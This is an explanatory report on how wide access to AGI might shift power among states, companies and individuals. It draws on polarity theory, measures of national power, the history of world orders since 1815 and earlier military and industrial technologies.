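# How AGI could shift power between states, organizations and individuals, and whether it leads to a multipolar world

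## What polarity means and how AGI could change it

In international relations, polarity is the number of states that are far more powerful than all others. A world with one such state is unipolar, a world with two is bipolar, and a world with three or more is multipolar. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any intellectual task humans can, might change that number, since economies, armed forces and governments all depend on intellectual work. One claim is that wide access to AGI would spread power from a few states to many states, organizations and individuals, moving the world towards multipolarity. This claim depends on access being wide and on what people and governments can do with AGI.

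Scholars and leaders disagree about how many poles the world has now. Leaders and analysts from Washington to New Delhi routinely call it multipolar, and Mohan (2026) observes in *The Multipolar Delusion* that they often treat this as self-evident. In *Back to Bipolarity*, Lind (2024) counts only two great powers, the United States and China, while other scholars still count one. Much of the disagreement comes from how they define power and how much of it they think a pole needs.

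### Power and poles

Power can mean the resources an actor holds (people, money, weapons and technology). It can also mean influence over outcomes. In *The Future of Power*, a talk at Chatham House, the political scientist Joseph Nye (2011) gave the usual short definition of power as the ability to affect others to get the outcomes one wants.

These two meanings give different answers about who was stronger in the Vietnam War. The United States had far greater resources than North Vietnam but did not achieve its goals, so it was the stronger side by resources and the weaker side by results. Kitchen (2026), in *Methods of National Power Analysis*, takes the case as a reason to equate power with neither. He defines power as a capacity, the probability of getting one's way in a particular relationship. He compares resources to a bottle of whiskey on a shelf, which can make somebody drunk only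 if somebody drinks it, with an effect that depends on the drinker and the setting. A data centre full of AI chips is also a resource whose effect depends on who uses it and in what setting.

Most work on polarity starts from resources, because analysts can count them. *Unipolarity, State Behavior, and Systemic Consequences* (Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth, 2009) gives the conventional definition of a pole as a state that commands an especially large share of the resources states use to achieve their ends, and that excels in all the main kinds. The main kinds are population and territory, natural resources, economic capacity, military might and competent institutions. The definition deliberately leaves out influence, so that whether a dominant state gets its way can be studied separately. By this standard, the paper reports, scholars largely agree that there were four or more poles before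 1945, two by about 1950 and one by the 1990s.

Because this report also covers organizations and individuals, it helps to define a pole as an actor strong enough that no other can settle major questions against its will without suffering unacceptable losses. A pole need not win its disputes or be as strong as the strongest actor.

Poles can be quite unequal, judging by Lind's figures. For each decade between 1820 and 1990, she compared the GDP of each state that scholars agree was a great power with that of the leading state. The median great power had 27 percent of the leader's GDP, and the middle half of the cases lay between 17 and 45 percent. The Soviet Union sustained the Cold War for decades, though even at its peak it had only about 44 percent of American GDP.

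GDP is a rough measure of power. Kitchen points out that Nigeria's GDP rose by 89 percent overnight in 2014, when statisticians rebased the figures, and no serious scholar would conclude that the country had become almost twice as powerful. Lind checks each measure against the agreed list of great powers. Total GDP separates them from other countries reasonably well, while GDP per head does not. Her percentages are therefore a fair guide to the past, though nobody can yet check whether they would hold in an economy where AGI does much of the work. A large economy is also not enough to make a country a great power. On her account, Japan and Germany have economies of great-power size but seem unlikely to build the armed forces to match, and India and Russia come close to the economic thresholds but fall far short on military spending.

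### Orders without poles, and power that leaves states

In a nonpolar order, many kinds of actor hold power and no small set of states dominates. Richard Haass, then president of the Council on Foreign Relations, argued in 2008 that the world was already becoming nonpolar, with dozens of actors exercising various kinds of power. A writer for The American Prospect (2008) asked whether the step from "several" centres of power to "numerous" ones deserved a new word. The objection has some force, because Haass calls the centres poles. But he also says that quite a few of them are not states, which is a difference in kind and not only in number. His argument applies less to military power, since by his count five countries and the European Union accounted for 80 percent of the world's defence spending.

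Nye distinguishes power transition from power diffusion, which discussions of a shifting world order tend to mix. Power transition is a shift of power from one state to another, such as the movement from West to East that he calls the recovery of Asia. Power diffusion is a shift from states, Eastern or Western, to organizations and individuals. He attributes diffusion to the falling price of information. When he worked in the Carter administration, one-metre-resolution photographs of any place on earth were secret and cost billions of dollars. By 2011, anyone could get better ones from Google Earth for free. Nye thought that governments now had to act alongside more organizations and individuals, not that the state was finished.

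Analysts who count only states can miss diffusion. Suppose two states each have 40 percent of all state holdings of some resource, and companies and individuals then take a quarter of every state's holding. The two leaders still each have 40 percent of what states hold, so the world looks as bipolar as before, even though governments have lost a quarter of their holdings.

In a 2011 talk, Nye described power as a game on three chessboards, one above another. He judged the top board, military relations among states, to be unipolar, and the middle board, economic relations among states, to be multipolar. The bottom board covered whatever crosses borders outside government control, such as financial flows, terrorism and pandemics, and he said it "makes no sense" to speak of unipolarity or multipolarity there. Jeremy Greenstock, the former British ambassador to the United Nations who chaired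 the talk, doubted that the boards were so separate, because multinational companies also have an enormous effect on the economic board.

Greenstock's doubt applies strongly to AI. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal compares more than $109 billion of American private investment in AI in 2024 with roughly $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in fiscal year 2025. He treats the leading developers as geopolitical actors in their own right.

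### What AGI is, and what access to it means

*High vs. Low AGI* (Antonio Max, 2025) describes AGI as systems that perform across varied domains "at or beyond human proficiency". Other definitions are similar but differ on which humans and which domains count. A system may match an average adult but not a leading specialist, or beat people at exam questions but fail at a job that takes weeks without supervision. Depending on where they set the bar, informed people think AGI already exists, is a few years off or is a distant prospect. Segal uses "superintelligence", a higher bar, for a hypothetical AI that surpasses human intelligence across all fields. What a system lets its holders do, and who those holders are, matters more for the distribution of power than what the system is called.

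Different actors may have different kinds of AGI. Max distinguishes public-facing AGI, which companies sell as a product, from state-grade AGI, which governments keep for defence and intelligence. He does not measure either kind, so the size of any gap between them is unclear. Still, companies could sell AGI to the public while the systems that matter most in a conflict stay secret.

Access also comes at three levels. An actor can use a system that someone else hosts, run a copy on machines it controls, or build a frontier system, which means training one of the most capable systems of its time. The simplest way to run a copy is to download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are available to anyone.

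| Access | A state | A company | A person |
|---|---|---|---|
| To use | A ministry translates documents with a chatbot that a foreign firm hosts | A law firm drafts contracts with a hosted service | A student asks a chatbot to explain a proof |
| To run | An army installs an open-weight model on servers with no internet link | A hospital group runs a model in its own data centre, so that patient records stay there | A hobbyist runs a small model on a home computer |
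| To build | A government trains a frontier model at a national computing centre | OpenAI, Google or Anthropic trains its next model | Nobody can do this alone; a founder who controls an AI company comes nearest |

The levels differ in how much the holder depends on others. A firm that hosts a system can raise the price or close the account. Segal warns that companies could cut weaker states off from data, models or compute (the processing power that trains and runs AI) in a dispute over taxes or regulation. An actor that runs its own copy would keep it after such a dispute, but it still needs chips and electricity, and has to wait for someone else to build a better model.

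Forecasts about AI applications can appear to conflict with forecasts about the models they run on. In the RAND study *AI and Geopolitics*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2023) expected the ability to create powerful AI applications to become "increasingly diffuse" as computing power grew and open-source tools matured. Segal fears that middle powers, states with real influence other than the United States and China, will never catch up if developing models continues to require enormous amounts of energy, compute and capital. Both could be right, because a firm can build an application on a model that it could never have trained. But Pavel and colleagues also wrote that computing power was widely available to companies large and small. That claim has not held up for frontier training. By Segal's figures, the United States and China together had about 90 percent of the world's AI computing-cluster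 performance in May 2025.

### The claim in four steps

The claim that AGI leads to multipolarity needs all of the following to be true:

1. Access to AGI spreads.
2. Access gives its holders capability.
3. Smaller actors gain relatively more than larger ones.
4. Their gains make them independent poles.

Each of these can fail while everything above it in the list holds.

Access will not spread if developers keep their best systems for themselves, sell them only to approved customers or give the public a weaker version. A government could also close off access by taking over development. Pavel and colleagues imagined a scenario in which the United States and a few partners do this and monopolize computing resources, advanced algorithms and talent.

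Access to AI may spread without the capability to use it. A health ministry with a system that designs vaccines still needs a factory, staff to run trials and people willing to be vaccinated. In the book behind his talk, as a reviewer notes in the Cato Institute's *How America Stays Number One*, Nye called turning resources into results "power conversion", and countries differ in how well they do it. The experts Pavel and colleagues consulted in 2023 thought China was unlikely to produce major new advances in AI but might be better than the United States at putting existing AI to work. Segal reports that middle powers hope spreading AI through their economies will matter at least as much as inventing it.

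If AGI makes everyone more capable, smaller actors catch up only if they gain proportionally more. A state with 15 percent of the leader's GDP stays at 15 percent if AGI doubles both economies. To reach Lind's median of 27 percent while the leader's economy doubles, its economy would have to grow to 3.6 times its present size. Small actors might outpace large ones, because a government with few engineers and lawyers gains more from cheap expertise than one that already employs thousands. But Segal notes that if advanced models can speed up AI development itself, the gap between the leaders and their followers could widen.

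Finally, an actor can close much of the gap and remain dependent. A billion people might use AI for work that once required an expert, and their countries might grow faster than the leaders, while two countries host every system they rely on. Those two could threaten to switch the systems off, and a state that must give in to such a threat is not a pole. Organizations and individuals are even further from being poles. Nye observed that al-Qaeda killed more Americans in 2001 than the government of Japan did in December 1941, but the capacity to do such harm is much less than the capacity to resist a great power over trade, territory or law.

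A failure at any of these points would defeat the claim about access, but it wouldn't settle how many poles the world will have. India could still become a pole through ordinary growth and higher military spending, and a middle power could train its own frontier system even if everyone else kept theirs closed.

### Four orders that could result

One state could come to dominate. The most likely route begins when access to the best AI is closed and the state that has it uses it to develop the next generation sooner than its rivals, extending its lead.

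The United States and China could instead remain the two poles. Segal describes the AI world as bipolar today. It could stay that way even if many others can use AI systems and run them, as long as only these two countries can build them. *Three Scenarios for a Post-Trump World* (Brands, 2026) includes a renewed Cold War between Washington and Beijing among its possible futures.

Several states could become poles, as the claim predicts. Middle powers would need military strength, as well as secure control of enough computing power, energy, chips and talent to refuse the demands of both leaders. Brands describes an unfriendly multipolar world in which regional empires each hold a sphere of influence.

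If companies, groups and individuals gained so much power that no small set of states could dominate, the order would be nonpolar rather than multipolar. The claim that AGI will lead to a multipolar world is imprecise about this distinction, because it predicts that power will spread to organizations and individuals as well as to states. A smaller shift could still matter. Pavel and colleagues sketched a world in which private American corporations direct almost all AI research and the government buys what they invent. A count of states would still put the United States at the top, but company executives would make many of the decisions.

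## The historical record of world orders since 1815

By the usual count, the world went from several great powers, or poles, to two in 1945 and one in 1991. These two changes, and a third that may be under way, show what has made states into poles and how much technology contributed.

### What changed the number of poles

In 1815 the countries that had defeated Napoleon settled the borders of Europe at the Congress of Vienna. Britain, Russia, Austria and Prussia were the leading victors, and they soon let France back into their consultations. These five remained the great powers for about half a century. The group of great powers then changed, but the order stayed multipolar. Prussia brought most of the German states into a single empire in 1871, Italy unified, and the United States and Japan had become great powers by about 1900.

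Most of these changes came from uneven economic growth, with industrialization as the main technological cause. No country led in everything. Just before the First World War, Britain had the largest navy, Germany had a bigger economy and army than Britain, Russia had an even bigger army, and the United States had the largest economy of the four.

The Second World War reduced the number of great powers to two, the United States and the Soviet Union. The Allies defeated and occupied Germany and Japan. Britain and France were on the winning side but ended the war exhausted and indebted, and they lost most of their empires over the next two decades. Carl Bildt, a former prime minister of Sweden, recalls in *No more superpowers* that people very briefly called the British Empire a superpower too. The Soviet Union had suffered terribly, but its army controlled eastern Europe, and the American economy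 had grown during the war. Nuclear weapons later widened the existing gap between these two and everyone else. The Soviet Union already dominated half of Europe when it tested its first bomb in 1949.

The next change came when the Soviet Union collapsed. Its growth had been slowing since the 1970s. Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms loosened Moscow's hold on the republics, and in 1991, after a failed coup, the union broke up into fifteen countries. Technology played some part, because Soviet industry struggled in the 1980s to match weapons built on American electronics. Russia inherited the Soviet nuclear arsenal, but even the most destructive technology was not enough to keep it a pole.

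Since then the main change has been China's growth. After 1978 the Chinese government opened the economy to markets and foreign investment, and Chinese firms adopted much technology invented elsewhere. Mohan puts China's economy at about two-thirds the size of America's. The American military lead has also shrunk. *American Primacy in Perspective* (Foreign Affairs, 2002) projected that the United States would spend more on defence in 2003 than the next 15 to 20 countries combined. In 2025 it spent more than the next six combined, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2026).

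### Measures of national power

The most common measure of national power in research on war is the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), from the Correlates of War project. The chapter *The Balance of Power and War* lists its six components: military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, energy consumption, total population and urban population. A country's score is the average of its shares of the world total in each component, so it lies between 0 and 1. A country with a tenth of the world total in every component would score 0.1.

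The index is useful for history because the current version, Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*, covers 1816 to 2022. It is less useful for judging a modern economy because three of its six components are counts of people, and none directly covers software, finance or advanced manufacturing. By this index, China overtook the United States in the 1990s, when hardly anyone thought China was the stronger country.

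Beckley argues in *The Power of Nations* that gross figures such as population and GDP mislead because they leave out a country's liabilities. A large population produces a lot, but it also needs food, policing and social services, and a government can use only what remains after those costs against a rival. These net resources are hard to observe directly, so Beckley approximates them by multiplying GDP by GDP per head.

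Beckley's measure, which multiplies GDP by GDP per head, makes China look much weaker relative to America than GDP alone does. If China's economy is two-thirds the size of America's and its population is about four times as large, its GDP per head is about one-sixth of the American figure. China then has 67 percent of American power by GDP but only 11 percent by Beckley's measure (two-thirds times one-sixth). Those figures use market exchange rates. Adjusting for lower Chinese prices makes China's economy about a third larger than America's, which raises its score on Beckley's measure to roughly 44 percent.

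Multiplying by GDP per head also produces some odd results. The Netherlands scores several times as high as India, a nuclear-armed country with about eighty times its population. Beckley's correction is sensible for estimating how much a large, poor country can spare to compete with a rich one, but it overcorrects when used as a general ranking.

Military spending is a closer measure of what a country has set aside for fighting. China spent an estimated $336 billion in 2025, 35 percent of the American figure. But one year's spending does not measure the forces a country has built up over decades, and a dollar buys more soldiers in some countries than in others. High spending alone also does not make a country a great power. Ukraine ranked seventh in 2025, ahead of France and Japan, because it was spending 40 percent of its GDP on a war for survival.

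### The effective number of powers

Whichever resource one chooses, it helps to summarize how concentrated it is. The effective number of powers does this with one formula:

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

Each s is one holder's share of the total, written as a fraction. If four countries each hold a quarter, the squares add up to 4 × 1/16, or 1/4, and N is 4. If one of the four takes share from the others, N falls. Economists use the same sum of squares to measure market concentration.

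Squaring gives large holders extra weight. Poulshock (2019), in *The Foundations of Political Realism*, uses the same sum in a mathematical model of power struggles. He assumes that a state would rather face five rivals with one unit of power each than one rival with five. The squares add up to 5 in the first case and 25 in the second.

The calculation for military spending in 2025, using SIPRI's figures, looks like this:

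| Country | Share of world spending | Share squared |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 33.0% | 0.1092 |
| China | 11.6% | 0.0135 |
| Russia | 6.6% | 0.0043 |
| Germany | 3.9% | 0.0016 |
| India | 3.2% | 0.0010 |
| Next 35 countries, squared separately | 35.5% | 0.0060 |
| Sum | 93.8% | 0.1356 |

The remaining countries spend too little to affect the result. One divided by 0.1356 is about 7.4.

This does not mean that the world has seven poles, because small countries push the number up even when none of them could resist the leader. If one country did a third of all military spending and thousands of tiny ones shared the rest, the formula would give about 9, although that world would plainly be unipolar. Counting only the United States, China and Russia gives 2.1, so the formula works better for following a trend than for counting poles.

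Even trends need careful interpretation. The American share fell by 4.3 percentage points between 2024 and 2025, which raises the effective number. But SIPRI counts military aid as spending by the donor, and the fall came mainly from the lack of new American aid for Ukraine. Nan Tian, who directs SIPRI's work on military spending, expects the decline to be short-lived. He told Asia Pacific Defence Reporter that Congress has approved more than $1 trillion for 2026.

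### Why alliances change the count

The calculation above treats each country as acting alone. Counting NATO's 32 members as one holder changes the result a great deal, because together they accounted for 55 percent of world military spending in 2025.

| How countries are grouped | Effective number |
|---|---|
| Every country separately | 7.4 |
| European NATO members combined, the United States separate | 5.9 |
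| All of NATO combined | 3.1 |
| NATO combined with Japan, South Korea and Australia | 2.6 |

The second row shows another problem with treating the effective number as a count of poles. The European members, not counting Türkiye, spent $559 billion, far more than China. If they merged their armed forces and acted independently of Washington, the world might gain a pole, but the effective number would fall from 7.4 to 5.9 because one large share would replace many small ones.

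Counting allies as one power makes sense only if they would fight together. Italy was allied with Germany and Austria-Hungary in 1914, but it stayed out when the war began and joined the other side in 1915. Scholars therefore usually call the world of 1914 multipolar, even though its great powers had formed two blocs. They use "polarity" for the number of powers and "polarization" for the division into blocs.

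NATO is more integrated than any alliance of 1914, and Mohan expects Europe to rely on American military power for many years. But he reports that President Trump has put control of Greenland, a territory of a NATO member, above preserving the alliance. The figure of 3.1 depends on a unity that NATO's members can no longer take for granted.

### The dispute over today's polarity

*Brooks and Wohlforth Reply* (2023) defends the two scholars' essay "The Myth of Multipolarity", which argued that the world is still closer to unipolarity than to anything else. They measure power by resources, so they do not count American failures in Afghanistan or Iraq as evidence against this view. A multipolar world needs at least three roughly matched states, and they think no third country comes near the United States and China. They also reject bipolarity. They counted 13 kinds of system, such as nuclear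 submarines and heavy transport planes, that let the United States operate across the world's air, seas and space. China had less than a fifth of the American level in eight of them. They accept that the American lead has shrunk, and call the result "partial unipolarity".

Mohan reaches a similar conclusion using a stricter test. He says a pole must be able to project military force worldwide, lead in technology and industry, anchor alliances, shape norms, provide public goods and absorb shocks to the system. He argues that only the United States qualifies and that its behaviour confirms this. When Trump imposed tariffs in 2025, the European Union gave way with little protest, and Japan agreed to invest $550 billion in the United States. When American forces seized Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, Russia and China condemned the operation but could do little about it.

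China's response to the tariffs is the best evidence Mohan gives against his own conclusion. Beijing restricted exports of rare-earth elements that American manufacturers need, and Washington negotiated. Mohan treats this as growing leverage that doesn't yet make China a pole, because China could not get most American technology sanctions lifted. But a country can be a pole without getting everything it wants. If a pole is a power that others cannot overrule on major questions without unacceptable losses, China qualified in that dispute and the European Union did not.

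The size of China's economy supports the bipolar reading. It is well above the 27 percent of the leader's GDP that Lind found for the median great power, and above the Soviet Union's peak of 44 percent. The American government's 2025 National Security Strategy called China a "near peer". Brooks and Wohlforth can correctly reply that China lacks the Soviet Union's military reach, but that reach matters less in a confrontation close to China's coast or over goods that only China can supply in quantity. *The End of the American Era*, a reply to their essay, accepts that the United States is still the most powerful country but argues that their indicators point away from unipolarity.

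Others think the world is already multipolar, or nearly so. In a January 2025 speech quoted by the think tank CIRSD, India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, said that "we can start to discern the emergence of real multipolarity". Emma Ashford, an American foreign-policy scholar, uses the term "unbalanced multipolarity". An unbalanced order can have several poles even if one or two are much stronger than the rest. IP Quarterly's *The Wider View* contrasts Ashford's term with Mohan's position. Fair Observer's *Is the Deep State Really That Fearful of Multipolarity?* (2026) describes a transition towards multipolarity and criticizes Mohan for looking only for a rival able to challenge Washington, while the centre of the world economy has moved to Asia.

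Wealth has spread, but it is hard to identify a third pole. Russia has the weapons, but its economy is too small. India has the population, but its GDP per head is below $3,000, compared with about $85,000 in the United States. The European Union has the money but no common army or government. Some also use "multipolarity" more as a goal than as a description. Mohan observes that China, Russia and many developing countries want multipolarity to constrain the United States, while the Trump administration uses the idea to justify giving up the responsibilities of leadership.

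Bildt goes further than any of them and says no superpowers are left. Russia has failed to subdue Ukraine, and he judges that Trump's war on Iran has produced little more than higher oil prices and a stalemate. He even asks whether Russia and the United States are now middle powers. His examples show that military strength does not guarantee victory, but this was also true in the bipolar world of the Cold War, when the United States lost in Vietnam and the Soviet Union failed in Afghanistan. Bildt's essay does not discuss China, even though the choice between a unipolar and a bipolar reading depends mostly on that country.

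On this evidence, the bipolar reading seems strongest if a pole is a state that can resist the leader. If a pole must be able to lead the world, Mohan's answer is more convincing.

### Whether two poles, many or one are most stable

Kenneth Waltz made the best-known case for two poles in "The Stability of a Bipolar World" (1964) and later in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He argued that when there are several great powers, each depends on allies for its safety and has to guess who will fight on whose side. Germany followed Austria-Hungary into war in 1914 because it could not risk losing its one dependable great-power ally. When there are only two great powers, each knows the other is its main danger and relies mostly on its own strength. When France left NATO's military command in 1966, the balance between Washington and Moscow hardly changed. Waltz admitted that two poles tend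 to overreact to each other, but he thought this less dangerous than miscalculation among many.

Karl Deutsch and J. David Singer argued the opposite in "Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability", also published in 1964. Two rivals can give each other their full attention, but in a world of five powers, each can give every other power only a quarter of its attention on average. Deutsch and Singer suggested that a quarrel needs some minimum share of a government's attention to escalate into war, so fewer quarrels would reach that point in a world with more powers. Five powers also form ten pairs, while two form only one. Deutsch and Singer saw these pairs as chances for cooperation that cuts across rivalries, since two governments that disagree over a border may still need each other in trade or against a third country. Waltz could reply that each pair is also a relationship in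 which a government might miscalculate.

William Wohlforth argued in "The Stability of a Unipolar World" (1999) that a world with one dominant state is stable. If the leader is far enough ahead, no other state can hope to replace it soon, which removes the usual cause of great-power war, a contest for first place. Weaker states also gain more by working with the leader than by opposing it. This argument explains wars between great powers better than wars in general. In "Unrest Assured" (2011), Nuno Monteiro pointed out that the United States had been at war for thirteen of the twenty-two years since the Cold War ended. A dominant state with no equal to fight may still fight weaker states often, because no other state can stop it.

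History supports parts of all three arguments. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly, as Waltz would expect, but both had nuclear weapons for nearly the whole period, so the record cannot show whether they would have avoided war without them. The number of great powers cannot explain why the multipolar order went almost forty years after 1815 without a war between them but later produced both world wars.

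Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey published a statistical test in 1972 of how the concentration of capabilities among the major powers related to war, using data from 1820 to 1965. Greater concentration went with more war in the nineteenth century but less in the twentieth.

### Whether the sequence predicts anything

From 1815 to 1991 the number of poles fell from five or more to two, and then to one. These two completed changes are weak evidence of a trend towards concentration, partly because they had different causes. The first came from a world war that removed several great powers at once, and the second from the peacetime breakup of the Soviet Union. The possible third change comes from another cause, one country's rapid growth. Because the causes differ, the fall in 1945 does not help anyone estimate the chance that a superpower will dissolve.

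The record is also narrow. Poulshock notes that theories of the balance of power rest mainly on modern European history, which is an unrepresentative sample. In ancient China, the Warring States period began with several competing powers and ended in 221 BC, when one of them, Qin, had conquered the rest. Multipolarity there gave way directly to domination by a single state, which never happened in Europe after 1815.

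Experts who knew this history well have had mixed success at forecasting. In 1964 Waltz expected bipolarity to last the rest of the century. In 1993, after it had ended, he thought China, Japan, and Germany or a united western Europe might become great powers within ten to twenty years. China did, while Japan and Europe remained under American protection. The Ideas Letter's *Power without Ideology* predicts that the next multipolar order will resemble neither the European one after 1815 nor the Cold War. If so, the old cases would be an even weaker guide.

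China's rise is the nearest precedent for the claim that wide access to AGI would create new poles. Dozens of countries could buy much of the technology behind that rise, and many grew richer by using it, but only China came close to matching the United States. Unlike the others, it combined a population of over a billion, a government able to direct investment on a huge scale, and forty years of fast growth in which to turn imported methods into its own industry and armed forces.

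## Earlier technologies that concentrated or spread power

George Orwell published *You and the Atom Bomb* in October 1945, two months after the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He argued that an age tends towards despotism when its most important weapon is expensive or hard to make, and that ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. He called tanks, battleships and bombers tyrannical weapons, and rifles, muskets, longbows and hand grenades democratic ones. He added that a simple weapon helps the weak only "so long as there is no answer to it".

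Orwell applied the rule to countries as well as to people. Even poor countries could get rifles, but only industrial ones could build bombers, and by his count the number of states able to fight a large-scale war had fallen from five in 1939 to three. He expected the atomic bomb to continue this trend, because only three or four countries had the industry to make it. If it had been as cheap as a bicycle, he thought, the result might have been barbarism, or the end of both national sovereignty and the police state. The claim that wide access to AGI would spread power rests on much the same reasoning, applied to software.

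### Orwell's rule and five technologies

| Technology | Who could make it | Who could use it | Who gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siege artillery (15th century) | Rulers who could pay for skilled founders and a great deal of metal | Armies with gunners, powder and heavy transport | Kings and sultans, at the expense of nobles and cities behind old walls |
| Mass-produced rifles (19th and 20th centuries) | Factories in a growing number of countries | Almost anyone, after brief training | Industrial armies, and later rebels as well |
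| Nuclear weapons | The United States in 1945, nine states today | Governments only | Their owners, mainly through protection from attack |
| The internet | American government researchers, then companies | Billions of people | Users, a few large companies, and governments that monitor traffic |
| Small drones | Workshops and hobbyists, often with Chinese parts | Armies, armed groups and individuals | Weaker forces, until their opponents adapted |

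Siege artillery fits the rule well. In 1453 the Ottoman sultan Mehmed II took Constantinople with enormous cannon. Orban, who cast the largest, had first offered his services to the Byzantine emperor, who could not afford them. Kings also used cannon against their own nobles, whose castle walls no longer protected them. But within a century Italian engineers had designed low, thick, angled ramparts that resisted cannon fire, and sieges became slow again. Dutch towns held out behind such ramparts against Spain, then the strongest power in Europe.

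Rifles fit the pattern less well. Orwell credited the musket with the success of the American and French revolutions, yet the absolute monarchies of eighteenth-century Europe armed their soldiers with much the same muskets. The age of the rifle was also the height of European empire. By 1914, according to CNAS (2021), a think tank in Washington, Europeans occupied or controlled over 80 percent of the world's land. Orwell wrote that rifles had helped peoples such as the Boers and the Abyssinians fight for independence, but the Boers lost their war with Britain in 1902. Abyssinia (now Ethiopia) defeated an Italian army in 1896, but Italy returned with aircraft and poison gas and conquered it in 1936. Imperial armies had rifles too, along with heavier weapons and the money for a long war.

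Orwell correctly predicted that private groups would not get nuclear weapons and that the great powers would avoid using them on each other, but he wrongly expected the outlook for subject peoples to worsen. Most European colonies won independence within thirty years, even though Britain and France had the bomb by 1960, because nuclear weapons are of little use for governing a hostile population. The cost barrier also fell, and poor countries such as Pakistan and North Korea now have nuclear weapons. These weapons have not made them poles, but they give other states a strong reason not to invade.

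The American government paid for the network that became the internet. According to Cronin (2020), in *Technology and Strategic Surprise*, Washington began to open information technologies to worldwide commercial development in 1993. She writes that this in effect gave rivals as much access as allies. A few owners still kept much of the control. Anyone can use GPS, which also came from American public research, but the American military runs the satellites and deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until 2000. Russia, China and the European Union run their own systems so that they don't have to depend on GPS.

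Small drones show why Orwell's condition that a weapon has no answer matters. Ukraine has destroyed tanks with drones that cost a tiny fraction as much. Russia soon used drones in large numbers too, and both armies learned to jam the radio signals that guide them. Both now fly drones on long fibre-optic cables, which jamming does not affect. Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, sees the fields of discarded cable as a reminder that a new military technology brings countermeasures.

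Across these cases, the cost of a weapon is a good predictor of who can get it, but not of who gains from it. Who gains depends heavily on whether the other side also has the weapon and how each side uses it.

### Money and organizational change

The political scientist Michael Horowitz (2010), in *The Diffusion of Military Power*, proposes adoption-capacity theory to explain why some armed forces gain from an innovation and others do not. He argues that adopting a new way of fighting takes money and a capacity for organizational change. The money needed depends on the price of the hardware and on whether commercial firms already make something similar. The organizational change needed depends on how far an armed force must alter its recruiting, training and operations. It is greatest when an innovation changes what the force sees as its main task, or lowers the standing of its elite, such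 as fighter pilots in an air force.

Aircraft carriers required a lot of money and organizational change. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) recounts that the British navy invented the carrier in 1918 but used its planes mainly as spotters for battleships, which its admirals had spent their careers commanding. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in the battleship, and they realized that a carrier could serve as a mobile airfield with its own striking power. The Soviet Union later tried for decades to master carrier warfare but failed because launching planes, recovering them and coordinating with other ships are so difficult.

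Some innovations need little new equipment. In the mid-nineteenth century every country in Europe had railways, rifles and the telegraph, but Prussia was the first to combine them to move and direct large armies quickly. Cronin gives a similar example from 1940, when Germany had better radar than Britain but Britain had built its radar into every part of its air defence.

The table below combines Horowitz's two requirements. Each box gives the likely result, a past example and a possible use of AGI.

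| | Little organizational change | Much organizational change |
|---|---|---|
| **Low cost** | Most forces adopt it, and nobody keeps an advantage for long. Better rifles for existing infantry; a chatbot that drafts an army's reports | Flexible newcomers gain. Suicide bombing; a small force that reorganizes around AI-guided drones |
| **High cost** | Rich powers keep their lead. Larger versions of existing warships; a secret frontier system that speeds up existing intelligence work | Few can adopt it, and an established power may fail to. Aircraft carriers; a command system that runs whole operations on a state's own frontier AI |

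Under the theory, how much cost limits the spread of AGI depends on the level of access. Training a frontier system is so expensive that few actors can build one. Using or copying one is much cheaper, and commercial demand should speed its spread, as it did with railways. Merchants wanted fast shipping, so dense rail networks appeared in many countries and no army could keep a lasting advantage from them.

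In his 2018 article, Horowitz considered two possible futures for narrow AI, which does one kind of task. If the main military uses stay close to commercial products, many countries can follow quickly and the gaps between them shrink. If the most important uses have no civilian equivalent, as may be true of software that manages a battle, competition stays among leading militaries, such as those of the United States, China and Russia. General systems make the first outcome more likely, since one model can plan deliveries for a shop or an army. But only a few armed forces could connect that model to secret sensors and weapons.

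Smaller actors have their best chance of gaining more than larger ones when a technology requires organizations to change. Armed forces readily adopt AI that leaves everyone's job and rank alone, as in Horowitz's example of Project Maven, an American programme to analyse drone video automatically. They adopt AI more slowly when it threatens a powerful group. The American military did not fund the X-47B, an experimental drone that could take off from and land on carriers by itself. A younger organization with fewer careers to protect might move faster. Even so, the countries that gained from disruption in Horowitz's cases, such as Prussia, the United States, Japan and the Germany of 1940, were already major powers. Strong states overtook each other more often in his cases than weak states caught up with them.

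The theory is also hard to use for prediction, because nobody can easily measure an organization's flexibility before it tries to change. When Horowitz studied suicide bombing, he used the age of terrorist groups as a measure, treating older groups as more rigid. Critics writing for H-Diplo/ISSF, an online forum for security scholars, replied that size would be a better measure. A forecast about AGI would face the same problem, since Google is younger than any major army but larger than many.

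### Inventing a technology and spreading it

General-purpose technologies, such as electricity, have uses in almost every industry. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that a country rises by spreading such a technology through its whole economy faster than its rivals do, rather than by dominating the newest and fastest-growing industries, as many scholars think. Spreading the technology takes decades and depends more on having many people with ordinary engineering skills than on having the best inventors.

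Ding's first case is Britain's lead in the Industrial Revolution. He gives more weight to iron machinery, which manufacturers in many trades adopted, than to the cotton mills and steam engines of the usual explanation. Part of his evidence is that steam power added little to British productivity until well into the nineteenth century. France had outstanding scientists and elite engineering schools, but Britain had more mechanics who could install and repair machines and adapt them to new jobs.

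The strongest case for Ding's view is the period from 1870 to 1914. Germany dominated the chemical industry and made most of the world's synthetic dyes, but the United States became the most productive large economy. He credits machine tools and interchangeable parts, which spread from gun-making to sewing machines, bicycles and farm equipment. American colleges trained large numbers of mechanical engineers, and shared standards for items such as screws let factories use one another's parts. Electricity cannot explain the American lead, because it raised factory productivity mainly after the First World War.

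Ding uses Japan to test his theory on a country whose rise stopped. By the late 1980s, Japanese firms made most of the world's memory chips and much of its consumer electronics, and many Americans expected Japan to overtake the United States. It never did, and Ding argues this was because the United States trained far more software engineers and spread computers more widely through the rest of its economy.

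Three cases are too few to settle the question, and other factors could have affected the outcomes. The United States also had a huge domestic market and plentiful raw materials, and Japan had a financial crash in the 1990s. In an interview with ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, Ding said he was asking only how technology helped Britain lead in productivity, not fully explaining why it became a great power.

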